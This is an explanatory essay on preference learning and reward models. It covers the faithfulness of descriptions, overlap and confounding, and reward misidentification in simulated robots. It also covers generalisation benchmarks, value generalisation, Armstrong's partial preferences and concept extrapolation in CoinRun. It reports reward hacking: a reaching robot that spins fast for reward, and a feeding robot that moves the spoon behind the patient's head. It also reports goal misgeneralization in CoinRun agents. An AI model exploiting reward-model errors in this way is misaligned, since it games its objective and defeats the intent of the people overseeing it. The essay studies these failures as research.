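Suppose someone describes the formula for Ines's journeys as "it dislikes travelling at night". The formula scores the night bus below the other four journeys, which all run by day, so this description correctly predicts the formula's choice in every pair that includes the bus. But the formula contains only cost and hours, so the bus would get the same score if it left at noon with the same fare and journey time. The description is therefore wrong about why the formula ranks the bus last, although Ines herself may really hate travelling at night.

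Researchers can also apply the bus-rescheduling test to chatbot responses. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite responses, adding or removing the property that an explanation names, and checks whether the reward moves in the expected direction. It separately measures how well the explanation predicts the reward model's original preference. This gives much better evidence of what the reward model bases its preferences on than accuracy alone, although a rewrite can also change other properties. For instance, making a response more polite usually makes it longer.

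Liu and colleagues' 256 chosen directions gave an accuracy of 94.4% on one safety dataset, but random directions gave 93.0%. On two other datasets, the chosen directions were ahead by about two and three percentage points. Most of the accuracy therefore didn't depend on finding meaningful features, so high accuracy alone is weak evidence that a method has found them. Accuracy fell more when Zhang and colleagues used random weights, which is better evidence that their features mattered, but it doesn't show that they named those features correctly.

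Different descriptions can also fit the same data. Findeis and colleagues ran their method six times on AlpacaEval's original labels, and three of the resulting constitutions favoured verbose or redundant responses. Yet the method also produced an AlpacaEval constitution with a principle favouring concise responses. They stress that a principle can fit people's choices without being the reason for them, and that a constitution with no harmful principles doesn't show that the data are free of harmful biases.

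Movva and colleagues' features are more stable. When they repeated the analysis of HH-RLHF with a different random starting point, and again with different embeddings, they found close matches for most of the features they examined. The features' names are less reliable. On average, only about 20 of the 32 features in a dataset had a name that passed the test, and the correlation between a feature and its name averaged 0.33.

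They also compared the features with 5,000 explanations that people had written for their choices. In 60% of cases, the explanation matched at least one of the four most active features, compared with 33% for four random ones. This shows that the features often correspond to things people mention. It is weaker evidence that the features are people's real reasons, because people may be wrong about why they made a choice.

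### What a description leaves out

The unexplained part of a reward model may matter more than its size suggests. By default, Findeis and colleagues' method discards any principle that applies to fewer than one comparison in ten. This is sensible for summarising a dataset, but a reward model could have a terrible rule about suicide or weapons that affected one comparison in a thousand. The rule would not appear in the constitution, and leaving it out would hardly change the accuracy.

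A system trained on a reward model learns from the model's actual scores, not from a rubric that describes them. If the reward model gives high scores to some odd kind of response that the rubric doesn't mention, reinforcement learning can find and exploit it. A rubric that disagrees with the reward model on a quarter of pairs could miss many such responses.

### Editing the description

Developers would like to remove a bad criterion and get a better chatbot. Movva and colleagues came closest when they changed the training data and showed that the new reward model behaved differently. *SAFER* (2025) applies a similar test to features inside a reward model, using them to choose which training comparisons to corrupt or clean up.

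Zhang and colleagues changed the reward model directly by finding the feature most closely associated with safe responses and multiplying its weight by a constant. Scores for safe answers to safety questions rose clearly, and other scores hardly changed. Changing a weight in a weighted sum always changes the score when the feature is active, so the useful finding is that this feature was active mainly on safe answers to safety questions. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) goes further and tries to remove the influence of features associated with undeservedly high scores for steps in mathematical reasoning.

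None of this shows that editing a description would change a trained chatbot as intended. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on the edited reward model, and Movva and colleagues tested only the reward model trained on their relabelled data. Sodhi and colleagues say it is unclear how reliably removing an unwanted preference from a rubric leads to a better system. They propose training systems with edited rubrics and checking whether the targeted behaviour changes and whether new problems appear.

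### Which benefits have appeared

Of the benefits researchers hope to get from readable models, catching bad grounds for a preference before a system learns from them has the best support here. The researchers who studied the reward tree for flying knew the correct formula in advance, but these methods found votes against refusals and a tolerance for inaccurate answers without being told to look for them. Developers have also successfully corrected reward models, though the people whose preferences the models describe had no part in the changes.

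Some evidence suggests that descriptions can reduce the number of comparisons needed. With very little data, Findeis and colleagues' principles did better than a reward model fine-tuned on the same comparisons, though the researchers expect a reward model might do better with plenty of data. Movva and colleagues adjusted a general model to individual people by changing only its preference between paragraphs and lists. With 16 conversations from each person, this improved the AUC of the model's predictions by up to 1.1%. ARGO can't reduce the number of human comparisons in this way, because it needs a trained reward model to imitate.

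The evidence for better predictions in new situations is weak. Liu and colleagues compared their sparse-feature model with one that used the language model's full internal activity. The full version was at least as accurate on held-out comparisons. But when they used each model to filter a chatbot's own responses for further training, the chatbot trained with the sparse version scored between 0.3 and 1.2 points higher on three tests. They think this is because sparse features are less sensitive to the difference between the labelled responses and the chatbot's own. The gains are small and don't depend on anyone reading the features.

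## Why do models that predict familiar choices fail on new outcomes?

Suppose a railway runs its newest trains on its most punctual routes. In every pair of trains that Ines has compared, the better one was ahead by the same number of points for comfort as for punctuality. An analyst fits a utility function with one weight for each, and finds that three very different functions fit her answers equally well:

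| Weight on comfort | Weight on punctuality | Chance she takes a train one point better on both | Chance she takes a train two points more comfortable but one point less punctual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 98% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 73% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

The functions make identical predictions for every familiar pair, so we can't distinguish them by held-out accuracy. Their predictions are completely different for the new pair in the last column.

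The usual fitting method would give both features a weight of 1. It starts both weights at zero, and each comparison moves them by equal amounts because the two options always differ by the same amount on both features. The analyst would see a prediction of 73%, with no sign that other weights fit the same answers equally well but predict 98% or 12%.

Another thousand comparisons of the same kind wouldn't show which of the three functions is right, but about twenty between a train that is a point more comfortable and one that is a point more punctual usually would. The functions predict that Ines will take the more comfortable train 88%, 50% and 12% of the time.

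### When comparisons predict choices nobody has made

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) analyses such failures with ideas from medical trials. Each patient in a trial gets one treatment, and researchers want to know how that patient would have done on another. In preference learning, the treatment is a prompt with two responses, and the result is the person's choice. A reward model has to predict the choices people would have made between responses they never saw.

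No dataset could cover every possible prompt and pair of responses, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe texts by their features. Under four assumptions, people's average choice on an unseen pair equals their average choice on pairs in the data that have the same features. Many developers let users write their own prompts and then judge the answers, and this practice can violate all four assumptions.

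| Assumption | What it requires | How self-written prompts can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The recorded choice is the one the person would make given this prompt and these responses | The choice also depended on earlier messages that the data leave out |
| No confounding | Which texts people see is unrelated to what they prefer | Medical experts ask specialist questions, get answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than most people do |
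| Sufficient features | The features capture everything in the texts that affects the choice | The model learns features that mix up what a text is like with what the user wanted |
| Overlap | Every combination of features can occur | Questions about work nearly always get formal answers |

If medical experts compare most of the answers about rare diseases, expertise is confounded with topic, and people who read about rare diseases will seem to like jargon. A reward model would learn to score jargon-filled answers about these diseases highly, and a chatbot trained on it might then give them to a patient who has just received a diagnosis.

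Ines's trains violate only the overlap assumption, and the analyst doesn't need full overlap. If her utility is a weighted sum, one new kind of comparison is enough to determine both weights, even though most combinations of comfort and punctuality never appear. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that their assumptions are sufficient but not necessary. But the assumption of a weighted sum can also be wrong. For example, the best length for a summary is different from the best length for a story, so a model that gives length the same weight in both tasks will misjudge at least one of them.

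### What correlated features cost

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect of poor overlap using UltraFeedback, a dataset of chatbot responses with separate scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. They simulated a judge whose utility was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. They trained each reward model on 15,000 of the judge's choices and varied how strongly the two qualities were correlated within the pairs. The models received the texts but not the scores.

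The researchers tested each model on new pairs in which truthfulness and instruction-following were correlated as in its training data, and on pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

| Correlation in the training pairs | Accuracy on familiar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
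| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

From the top row to the bottom, accuracy fell by 1.7 points on familiar pairs and by 6.7 points on conflicting ones. A developer who checked only familiar pairs would hardly notice the problem. Conflicting pairs were harder even when the two qualities were uncorrelated, probably because the qualities partly cancel out and leave the responses closer in utility. Real data are most like the third row, since the correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63.

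A formula shows why the correlation does so much damage. As with Ines's time and money, only conflicting pairs reveal how the judge trades one quality against the other. If the differences follow a bell curve with correlation ρ, the share of conflicting pairs is

½ − arcsin(ρ)/π.

That share is 50% with no correlation, 30% at a correlation of 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. Even at 0.9, about 2,000 of the 15,000 training pairs would give information about the trade-off. Unlike with Ines's trains, a model could therefore learn the right weights from enough data like these, but this model had too few informative pairs.

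The second experiment tested confounding. In HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, people who judged helpfulness wrote ordinary requests, and people who judged harmlessness wrote prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels for the missing combinations, such as how someone who cared about helpfulness would judge the responses to a provocative prompt. These labels let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar vary how often the type of prompt matched the judge's aim.

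When the type of prompt always matched the judge's aim in training, an ordinary model that received the aim as an extra input was right on 64.1% of matched test pairs and 54.9% of mismatched ones. When they matched only half the time, it was right on 60.9% and 60.0%. Held-out accuracy would therefore have favoured the worse dataset, because the model could use the type of prompt as a shortcut that also worked on matched test pairs. The models also had the advantage of being given the judge's aim, since a company usually doesn't know each user's aim.

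A larger dataset with the same flaw would not solve the problem. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an automated judge that is biased towards long responses. Without unbiased human labels, more verdicts from this judge only make the biased estimate more precise.

### How well the training pairs connect to the new ones

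Overlap is rarely all or nothing, so it helps to have a number for how well a set of training pairs covers the outcomes on which someone will use the model. Pukdee and colleagues propose one that they call connectivity. For two candidate utility functions f and g, they calculate

average of (Δf − Δg)² over the training pairs / variance of (f − g) over the new outcomes,

where Δf is the difference that f assigns to the two outcomes in a pair. The top of the fraction measures how much the two functions disagree on the training pairs, and the bottom measures how much they disagree on the new outcomes. Connectivity is the lowest value of this fraction for any two functions the model could represent. For Ines's trains it is zero, because the functions with weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) agree on every training pair but not on new trains.

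The researchers prove that accuracy on new pairs is at least

(share of pairs with a true utility gap of at least k) − C / (k² × connectivity),

where k can be any positive number and C shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. Large gaps help because a moderate error is less likely to reverse the order of two outcomes that are far apart. Low connectivity hurts because errors that barely show on the training pairs can be large on the new ones.

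To see whether this matters for real data, they trained four simple reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different dataset. They tested all four on the same UltraFeedback pairs, labeled by a separate, stronger reward model.

| Training data | Typical score gap | Connectivity to the test pairs (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
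| SHP (votes on Reddit comments) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF had larger score gaps than the one trained on Reddit votes, but they ranked fewer test pairs correctly. Pukdee and colleagues say this is because the first two datasets focus on safety, while UltraFeedback covers general requests. A reward model can apparently give widely spaced scores that suggest confidence, even for outcomes its training data barely cover.

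Four datasets can't establish a general rule, though, and in these four, higher connectivity didn't always come with higher accuracy. PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but slightly higher accuracy. UltraFeedback was also less connected than the Reddit votes but more accurate. The researchers attribute this to its larger score gaps, but it also had the advantage of coming from the same source as the test. In their simulations, low connectivity reliably led to poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy.

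### What happens when a system looks for high scores

A held-out test measures how often a model is right on typical pairs of outcomes. A system trained on the model's scores searches for the outcomes that score highest. An outcome can score highly because it is good or because the model overrates it.

This selection effect can be fairly harmless. Suppose a model's score is the true utility plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model ranks 75% of pairs correctly. On average, the highest-scoring of 1,000 outcomes has a score of 4.6 and a true utility of 2.3, so half of its score is error, but the outcome is still excellent.

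Now suppose ten of the 1,000 outcomes are unlike anything in the training data, and the model's errors on those ten are ten times as large. Accuracy on random pairs would fall only from 75.0% to 74.6%. But the highest-scoring outcome would almost always be one of the ten, and its true utility would average about 0.2, barely better than a random pick. Searching through more outcomes would make this worse by turning up more unusual ones.

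Tien, He and colleagues demonstrated the problem in three simulated robot tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They generated 52,326 comparisons per task from a known reward function and fitted a reward model to them. They then trained one robot on the fitted model and another directly on the known reward function.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
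|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Poor training of the robots didn't cause the failures. In every task, the robot trained on the true reward succeeded more often than the robot trained on the learned reward, but the learned reward gave it a lower score. On the reaching task, it scored 3.4, while the robot trained on the learned reward scored 45.0.

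The reaching robot trained on the learned reward folded its arm and spun very fast. Speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the reward model gave it a small positive weight. That weight had little effect at ordinary speeds, but the robot could spin far faster than in any run in the training data.

The feeding robot failed for a different reason. Its reward model should have penalised the distance between the spoon and the patient's mouth, but it learned to penalise the signed difference in their positions, which becomes negative once the spoon passes the mouth. In nearly all the training runs, the spoon approached the face from the front, where both quantities decrease as the spoon gets closer. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

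Removing irrelevant features such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching robot but didn't help the feeding robot, because the spoon's position is relevant. Restricting a model to sensible named features, as Wojtowicz and colleagues did, might keep it from relying on irrelevant features but not from misusing relevant ones.

Missing information did even more damage. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the feeding robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. A robot that also couldn't observe the food but was trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time. The missing information prevented the reward model from learning the right goal, although the robot didn't need it to carry out the task.

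Noisy answers also made the robots' behaviour much worse, even though test accuracy stayed high. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from less data. These were small networks in simple simulations, so the success rates don't carry over to modern chatbots. But the results show that a reward model can judge familiar pairs almost perfectly and still be useless to optimise.

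### How reward models cope in 2026

Recent tests suggest that reward models for chatbots still have trouble with unfamiliar cases. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether they recognise that different users want different things. Language models wrote four responses to each of 1,097 prompts, varying in formality, length, technical detail, objectivity and structure. They then wrote a new prompt to suit each response. For a question about armed robbery, one new prompt asks for a precise legal definition, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. A good reward model should prefer the legal definition for the first and the casual explanation for the second.

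Zhou and Li tested 24 model configurations. The best accuracy on pairs was 70.0%, where guessing would give 50%. The best accuracy at picking the right response out of four was 49.3%, where guessing would give 25%.

Many models also changed their rankings when the prompt was reworded without changing its meaning. The most accurate model on pairs, a specialised reward model with 8 billion parameters, ranked the four responses in the same order for all three wordings 58% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a general language model almost thirty times larger, was about as accurate when asked to rank all four responses at once, but gave the same order only 16% of the time. Size alone therefore did not make rankings consistent, although the general models tested date from 2025 or earlier and are no longer the strongest available.

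RMGAP measures only sensitivity to style, and language models wrote all its prompts and responses, so it may not reflect how real users express what they want. It also doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar data, because the models it tests had different training sets, some of which may have included similar requests.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) measure this failure more cleanly in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They studied a method in which a small model learns from human or other trusted labels, and its predictions then serve as labels for a larger model. Researchers are interested in this method because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, training each reward model on one dataset and testing it on all three in its category.

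A large Llama model trained this way on the HelpSteer3 dataset was right on 75.7% of new HelpSteer3 pairs but only 54.4% of pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The same model scored 72.6% on the Anthropic data when trained on that dataset's own trusted labels. The two datasets differ in many ways, including the length of a typical preferred response, which is about seven times as long in HelpSteer3, and the kinds of annotators who made the judgments.

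Across all combinations, the large models trained on the small models' labels scored an average of 6.4 points lower on an unfamiliar dataset than a model trained on that dataset's trusted labels. The change of dataset accounted for 5.2 of those points and the small models' labels for the other 1.2, so better labels would have removed less than a fifth of the gap.

The average does not show how much the two categories differ. Going by the study's accuracy figures, changing the dataset lowered accuracy by 8.4 points for helpfulness but only 2.0 for harmlessness. On PKU-SafeRLHF, models trained on either of the other two harmlessness datasets scored 3 to 7 points higher than models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself. So training data from a different source is not always worse, and the name of a category such as "helpfulness" is a poor guide to whether preferences learned from one dataset will apply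 to another.

Some developers ask a general language model which option is better instead of fitting a model to people's comparisons. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had judged the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the test used only judgments they reported strong confidence in. Baig and colleagues chose this subject because automating safety research would require models to evaluate ideas whose quality is hard to verify.

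The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for human experts.

The model's score is imprecise because it is based on only 92 pairs, and random guessing would reach 60% about one time in 25. The models had not been trained on the experts' comparisons, so TASTE doesn't measure how well a reward model trained on them would do.

### How much the remedies help

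A common remedy is an ensemble of reward models trained separately on the same comparisons. Where their predictions differ, the developer can lower the score or ask a person. With the three functions for Ines's trains, the predictions for the new pair would clearly differ. But an ensemble may not contain such different functions. If every model starts from zero, all will end up with weights of 1 and 1 and predict 73%. Random starting weights would preserve some differences, but the usual penalty on large weights would gradually remove them. In a review of earlier experiments, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report some evidence that ensembles make trained systems more robust, but ensembles don't eliminate reward hacking, behaviour that earns a high score without being good.

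Another idea is to penalise the system for straying from the outcomes in the training data. Tien and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate how far the robot had strayed and subtracted a penalty from its reward. This made the behaviour worse at every penalty strength they tried, apparently because the robot exploited errors in the penalty too. That result is specific to a penalty based on a second learned model that was fixed before the robot's training began.

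Le and colleagues instead restrict how much the reward model changes when it learns from comparisons. Their method, ANCHOR, minimises

preference loss + λ × (change in the network's internal activity)²,

where λ sets the strength of the restriction. The hope is that the original language model already contains broadly useful features, which training on one narrow dataset would otherwise distort.

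ANCHOR reduced the average gap on unfamiliar datasets from 6.4 points to 5.5. It helped much more in some cases, such as the Llama model trained on HelpSteer3, whose accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness data rose from 54.4% to 61.2%. But for a Qwen model with the same training and test data, accuracy fell from 59.4% to 56.8%. On average, the method nearly eliminated the loss caused by the small models' labels, but the larger loss from the change of dataset remained.

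Developers can also design a model to keep influences separate. In the HH-RLHF experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar compared the ordinary model with one that had a shared network and separate outputs for helpfulness and harmlessness. A third model added adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict the judge's aim from the shared features, while the shared network is trained to make that prediction difficult. The table shows each model's accuracy on the mismatched pairs.

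| Training prompts that matched the judge's aim | Ordinary model | Separate outputs | Separate outputs with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |

When the prompts always matched, neither design helped, because the data couldn't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the judge's aim. With a few mismatched prompts, the third model was 3 to 5 points better than the ordinary one. Better data helped more, improving the third model by 10 points from the top row to the bottom.

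The most direct remedy is therefore to collect comparisons that separate the features. In theory, a learner that chooses its own questions can do this efficiently. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) tested this idea in six small grid games with deliberately misleading features. In three of them, the player carries a glass of water that ripples when the player moves and goes still when the player stops. If most of the recorded games end at the goal, still water predicts success, even though the water goes still wherever the player stops.

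Their method selects the recorded game that should reduce the model's uncertainty most, asks for comparisons to place it in a complete ranking, and trains on all the preferences the ranking implies. With the same number of questions as ordinary RLHF, it roughly doubled the average true reward in two of the six games, from 8.7 to 17.7 and from 3.5 to 7.2. The reward improved less in two others and little or not at all in the last two. Two established methods, which choose one pair at a time, were often no better than ordinary RLHF.

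Chen and colleagues ran each version only five times and say their statistical evidence is not particularly strong. They also kept the noise in the answers low. With real people, one wrong answer could put a game in the wrong place, as in Kirchner's sorted list.

Another way to get informative comparisons is to ask about what the trained system does. Christiano and colleagues had done this with their Atari players and simulated robots. Tien and colleagues tried it in a preliminary experiment with fifty rounds of new comparisons, each based on ten runs of the latest robot. Test accuracy stayed high, but the robot still behaved poorly. New comparisons evidently don't help much unless they correct the reward model's error about a particular feature.

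Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend generating pairs of responses that differ in only one feature, and asking people for the reasons behind their choices. They haven't tested this, and it is hard to make a response more truthful, for example, without also changing its length or tone. Their experiments do show how much such data could help, since removing the correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following raised accuracy on conflicting pairs by 6.7 points. But they knew which two qualities to separate because they had invented the judge. An analyst who didn't suspect that comfort and punctuality were correlated would have no reason to offer Ines a comfortable train that runs late.

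## What can a preference model say about outcomes unlike any that were judged?

A comfortable train that runs late is a new combination of familiar things, so an analyst could find out whether Ines wants it by asking a few well-chosen questions. But if she has never thought about travelling in a driverless car, the analyst can't find out whether she would like it by asking her to compare more trains and buses.

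### The value generalization problem

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), calls this the value generalization problem. People care about far more outcomes than their behaviour reveals. Almost nobody wants a scorpion in the bedroom, for instance, but few people have been in a situation that would show it. An AI system could match a person's values on every outcome they have shown an attitude to and still be wrong about all the others. The problem grows with the system's power. A program that picks songs only has to predict people's taste in music, but a system that could affect the whole world would have to predict what they think of catastrophes that have never happened.

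Data about other people help in some domains. Spotify can often use the listening habits of people with similar tastes to predict whether someone will like a band they have never heard. De Font-Reaulx argues that this won't work everywhere, because many values depend on personal circumstances that few others share, and some outcomes have no precedent for anyone.

The proposed solution is to infer values from other values. We can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom because it threatens their health, which nearly everyone values. The paper's appendix turns this into a formula, which in its simplest form comes to

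V(o) = r(o) + Σ [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)].

Here r(o) is how much the person values outcome o for its own sake, each x is something else they care about, and P is their estimate of a probability. Suppose getting home in time for dinner is worth 4 more to Ines than missing it, and she thinks a driverless car would raise her chance of making it from 50% to 90%. That adds 4 × 0.4, or 1.6, to the car's value, even though she has never judged a car like it.

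An ordinary utility function leaves out these connections. The formula the analyst fitted to Ines's five journeys deducts 0.641 for every hour of travel. If she dislikes long journeys only because they make her late for dinner, a long journey shouldn't bother her on a day when her parents eat late, but the formula would still deduct the same amount.

The argument is convincing for scorpions and most catastrophes, which would destroy things people already value. It helps less with the car, because Ines might simply hate sitting in a vehicle with no driver. That dislike would belong in r(o), which the formula takes as an input. The analyst also has to know her beliefs, and choices alone don't separate beliefs from values. In one example from the paper, a man who picks up a can of anchovies may want anchovies, or may want tuna and have misread the label. De Font-Reaulx offers no experiment,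 so it remains to be shown how well a system could make such inferences about real people.

### Adding up the parts

Another idea is to build new outcomes from parts the person has already judged. Kirchner hoped to do this in the LessWrong post on utility functions, but a reader objected that having both chocolate and vanilla ice cream isn't a lottery between them, so the utility of having both need not be the sum of their separate utilities. In the theorem's notation, "2 × vanilla" can't mean two scoops, because the 2 would be a probability, and probabilities can't exceed 1.

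Suppose someone assigns a utility of 0 to having no ice cream, 3 to having either vanilla or chocolate, and 4 to having both. A coin toss between vanilla and chocolate is then worth 3, and a coin toss between both flavours and nothing is worth 2. If the utilities of the two flavours added up, having both would be worth 6 and the person wouldn't care which coin toss they got. Anyone who prefers the first toss because it guarantees one ice cream therefore has utilities that don't add up, even though their preferences satisfy all the axioms.

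Kirchner agreed, but suggested that a good embedding (the list of numbers that represents a text) might represent "chocolate and vanilla" so that a simple weighted sum of its numbers gave the right utility. The reader replied that if the numbers for both flavours together are the sum of the numbers for each, the weighted sum again makes the utility of the pair the sum of the two utilities, which Kirchner had just agreed was wrong. Otherwise, someone still has to work out what the numbers for the combination should be.

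An embedding could include an extra number for "has both flavours", with a weight of −2, which would correctly bring the total to 4. But judgments about the separate flavours can't show that this weight should be −2. Twenty parts form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and any of these might need its own correction.

The reader also suggested a more promising version, which is to learn the embedding from many other people's preferences and then adjust it to one person. Modern reward models work somewhat like this, because they learn from many people's comparisons. Such a model can learn that a second dessert is worth less than the first if the data contain enough desserts. For a combination nobody has judged, it has to rely on whatever resemblance the network finds to combinations people have judged.

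### Armstrong's partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who wrote the paper on Occam's razor with Mindermann, proposed a way to build a full utility function from small, incomplete preferences. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a podcast interview, describes the plan as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. The AI system does most of the inferring, but people have to give it the right assumptions. The plan has four main steps:

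1. Find the person's partial preferences. Each one compares two situations that differ in a single respect, within the simple mental model the person is using at that moment. An example is not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of a mugging.
2. Estimate how strong each preference is.
3. Group similar preferences and extend each one to every possible situation, but only in its own respect. Fear of a mugging might become an aversion to violence and theft anywhere.
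4. Combine them into one utility function, giving more weight to stronger preferences. The person's preferences about their own preferences, such as wanting to be more generous, can change the weights.

*Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* makes the first step precise. Let w(n, v) be a world with n smiling people, where v stands for everything else about it. The preference "the more people smile, the better" then ranks two worlds only if they are otherwise identical:

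w(n, v) ≤ w(m, v′) if and only if v = v′ and n ≤ m.

It doesn't rank a world with more smiles and less food against one with fewer smiles and more food. A pairwise comparison of those worlds would combine the two considerations in one answer, but Armstrong wants to collect them separately.

Armstrong would find partial preferences by asking short hypothetical questions that don't put the person in an unusual state of mind, because a long or leading series of questions can create new preferences. He would give less weight to answers about extreme situations. For example, someone can say what they would do if plants were conscious, but a conscious plant might not be what they mean by "plant".

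*Toy model piece 5 combining partial preferences* reports that Armstrong's first method, which turned each preference into a utility function and added them up, could give two outcomes the same utility even when the person had directly preferred one to the other. Suppose the winner of each comparison gains half a point and the loser loses half a point. If Ines prefers the train to the lift, the lift to the bus, and the lift to the flight, the train and the lift both finish with half a point. A Bradley–Terry fit avoids this mistake because it accounts for which opponents each outcome beat.

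### Sorting rubes and bleggs

Armstrong worked through the whole procedure in *Full toy model for preference learning*. A robot stands beside a conveyor belt that carries rubes (red cubes) and bleggs (blue eggs). The aim is to recover the robot's own untidy preferences. It prefers a rube in the rube bin to one on the floor, and a rube on the floor to one in the blegg bin or on the belt. Its preferences about bleggs are similar but weaker, and none of them compares a blegg on the belt with one anywhere else. It also dislikes seeing any object move further along the belt.

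The resulting utility function rewards correct sorting and penalises mistakes, as it should. But it also gives a positive utility to a blegg at the start of the belt, which makes no sense. No comparison connected bleggs on the belt to bleggs elsewhere, so the method set the two groups' average utilities equal. Any method that learns from comparisons has to make an arbitrary choice like this when two groups of outcomes are never compared. The robot also has preferences about its preferences. One of them is that only the bins should matter, and applying it removes the strange values.

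Then a purple cube arrives. Armstrong describes three ways to extend the robot's utility function:

- Ignore anything that isn't a rube or a blegg. This requires a sharp line between a slightly purple rube and a slightly red purple cube.
- Treat the cube as partly a rube, with a correspondingly smaller reward for putting it in the rube bin.
- Use the two spare bins between the rube bin and the blegg bin, one for purple cubes and the other for purple eggs.

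All three give the same utilities for ordinary rubes and bleggs, so the robot could sort a million of them without showing which of the three is right. The choice depends on how the learning algorithm happens to generalise, on a default the designers pick, or on what the robot would want its preferences to be.

A purple icosahedron, a solid with twenty flat faces, is harder still. Its colour is halfway between red and blue, and it is roundish like an egg but has edges like a cube. Armstrong proposes using the other properties that the robot associates with each concept, in order of importance. Colour comes first but doesn't help. Sharp edges come next, so this robot treats the icosahedron as more like a rube. A robot with different associations might treat it as a blegg.

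Finally, objects appear that are alive, float or glow, and the robot can press a button to stop more from coming. If the robot cares only about sorting rubes and bleggs into bins, it can ignore the strange objects and has no use for the button. But if it also dislikes letting rubes leave the room, a cautious robot would press the button because some of the strange objects might count as rubes.

The example is useful because it shows each arbitrary choice, but it isn't evidence that the method would work on people. Armstrong invented the preferences and their weights, and assumed machine learning would group similar answers correctly. Similarity is also a poor guide when the original concept is unclear. One reader of the research plan valued positive conscious experiences but had no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system was having any. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning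 couldn't yet solve this.

### Steiner's criticism

Charlie Steiner, a LessWrong writer sympathetic to the aim, thought the plan had too many hand-designed parts. Image recognition researchers had spent years designing features that people could understand, and then much larger networks with almost no hand-designed features did better. Steiner expected value learning to go the same way, and he compared planning its parts in detail this early to designing a dam before learning how water and concrete behave.

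But Steiner didn't think a bigger model would be enough. Values appear only in descriptions of people that are more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. A model rewarded only for predicting what people do may be more accurate if it describes them at a lower level, where nothing corresponds to what they want. Steiner also distrusted using people's preferences about their preferences, because people often endorse principles that would be disastrous if a machine followed them literally.

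Later developments support the first part of the criticism. Language models now supply the kind of associations Armstrong wanted to map, and Wojtowicz and colleagues used one to propose sensible reasons for a choice without designing them by hand. The warning about prediction still applies, since a model can predict choices accurately from features the person doesn't care about. A reader added that people might reject a utility function they couldn't understand, which is a fair reason to keep parts of it readable.

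### When a goal and its usual companion come apart

Armstrong later worked on these problems at the company Aligned AI (AXRP, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, 2022). *Concept extrapolation key posts* defines concept extrapolation as safely extending a concept or goal from a narrow training situation to a more general one. Its extreme example is a system that has to recognise human beings in a description of the world made only of quantum fields.

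In the video game CoinRun, a character starts on the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so agents earn the same reward whether they learn to get the coin or to go right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) moved the coin to random places and found that trained agents often ran past it to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in more of the training levels made this rarer, but someone has to anticipate the problem to know to do that.

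Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tried to solve this problem without any rewards from the new levels. Their agent explored 50 of these levels, and an algorithm compared the scenes from them with the rewarded and unrewarded scenes from training. The algorithm produced two reward functions that both fitted the training data, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A "prudent" version of the agent maximised the average of the two. Another version showed a person a typical high-scoring image for each function and asked which was right.

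| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Maximises the average of both reward functions | 65.4% |
| Asks one question | 71.7% |

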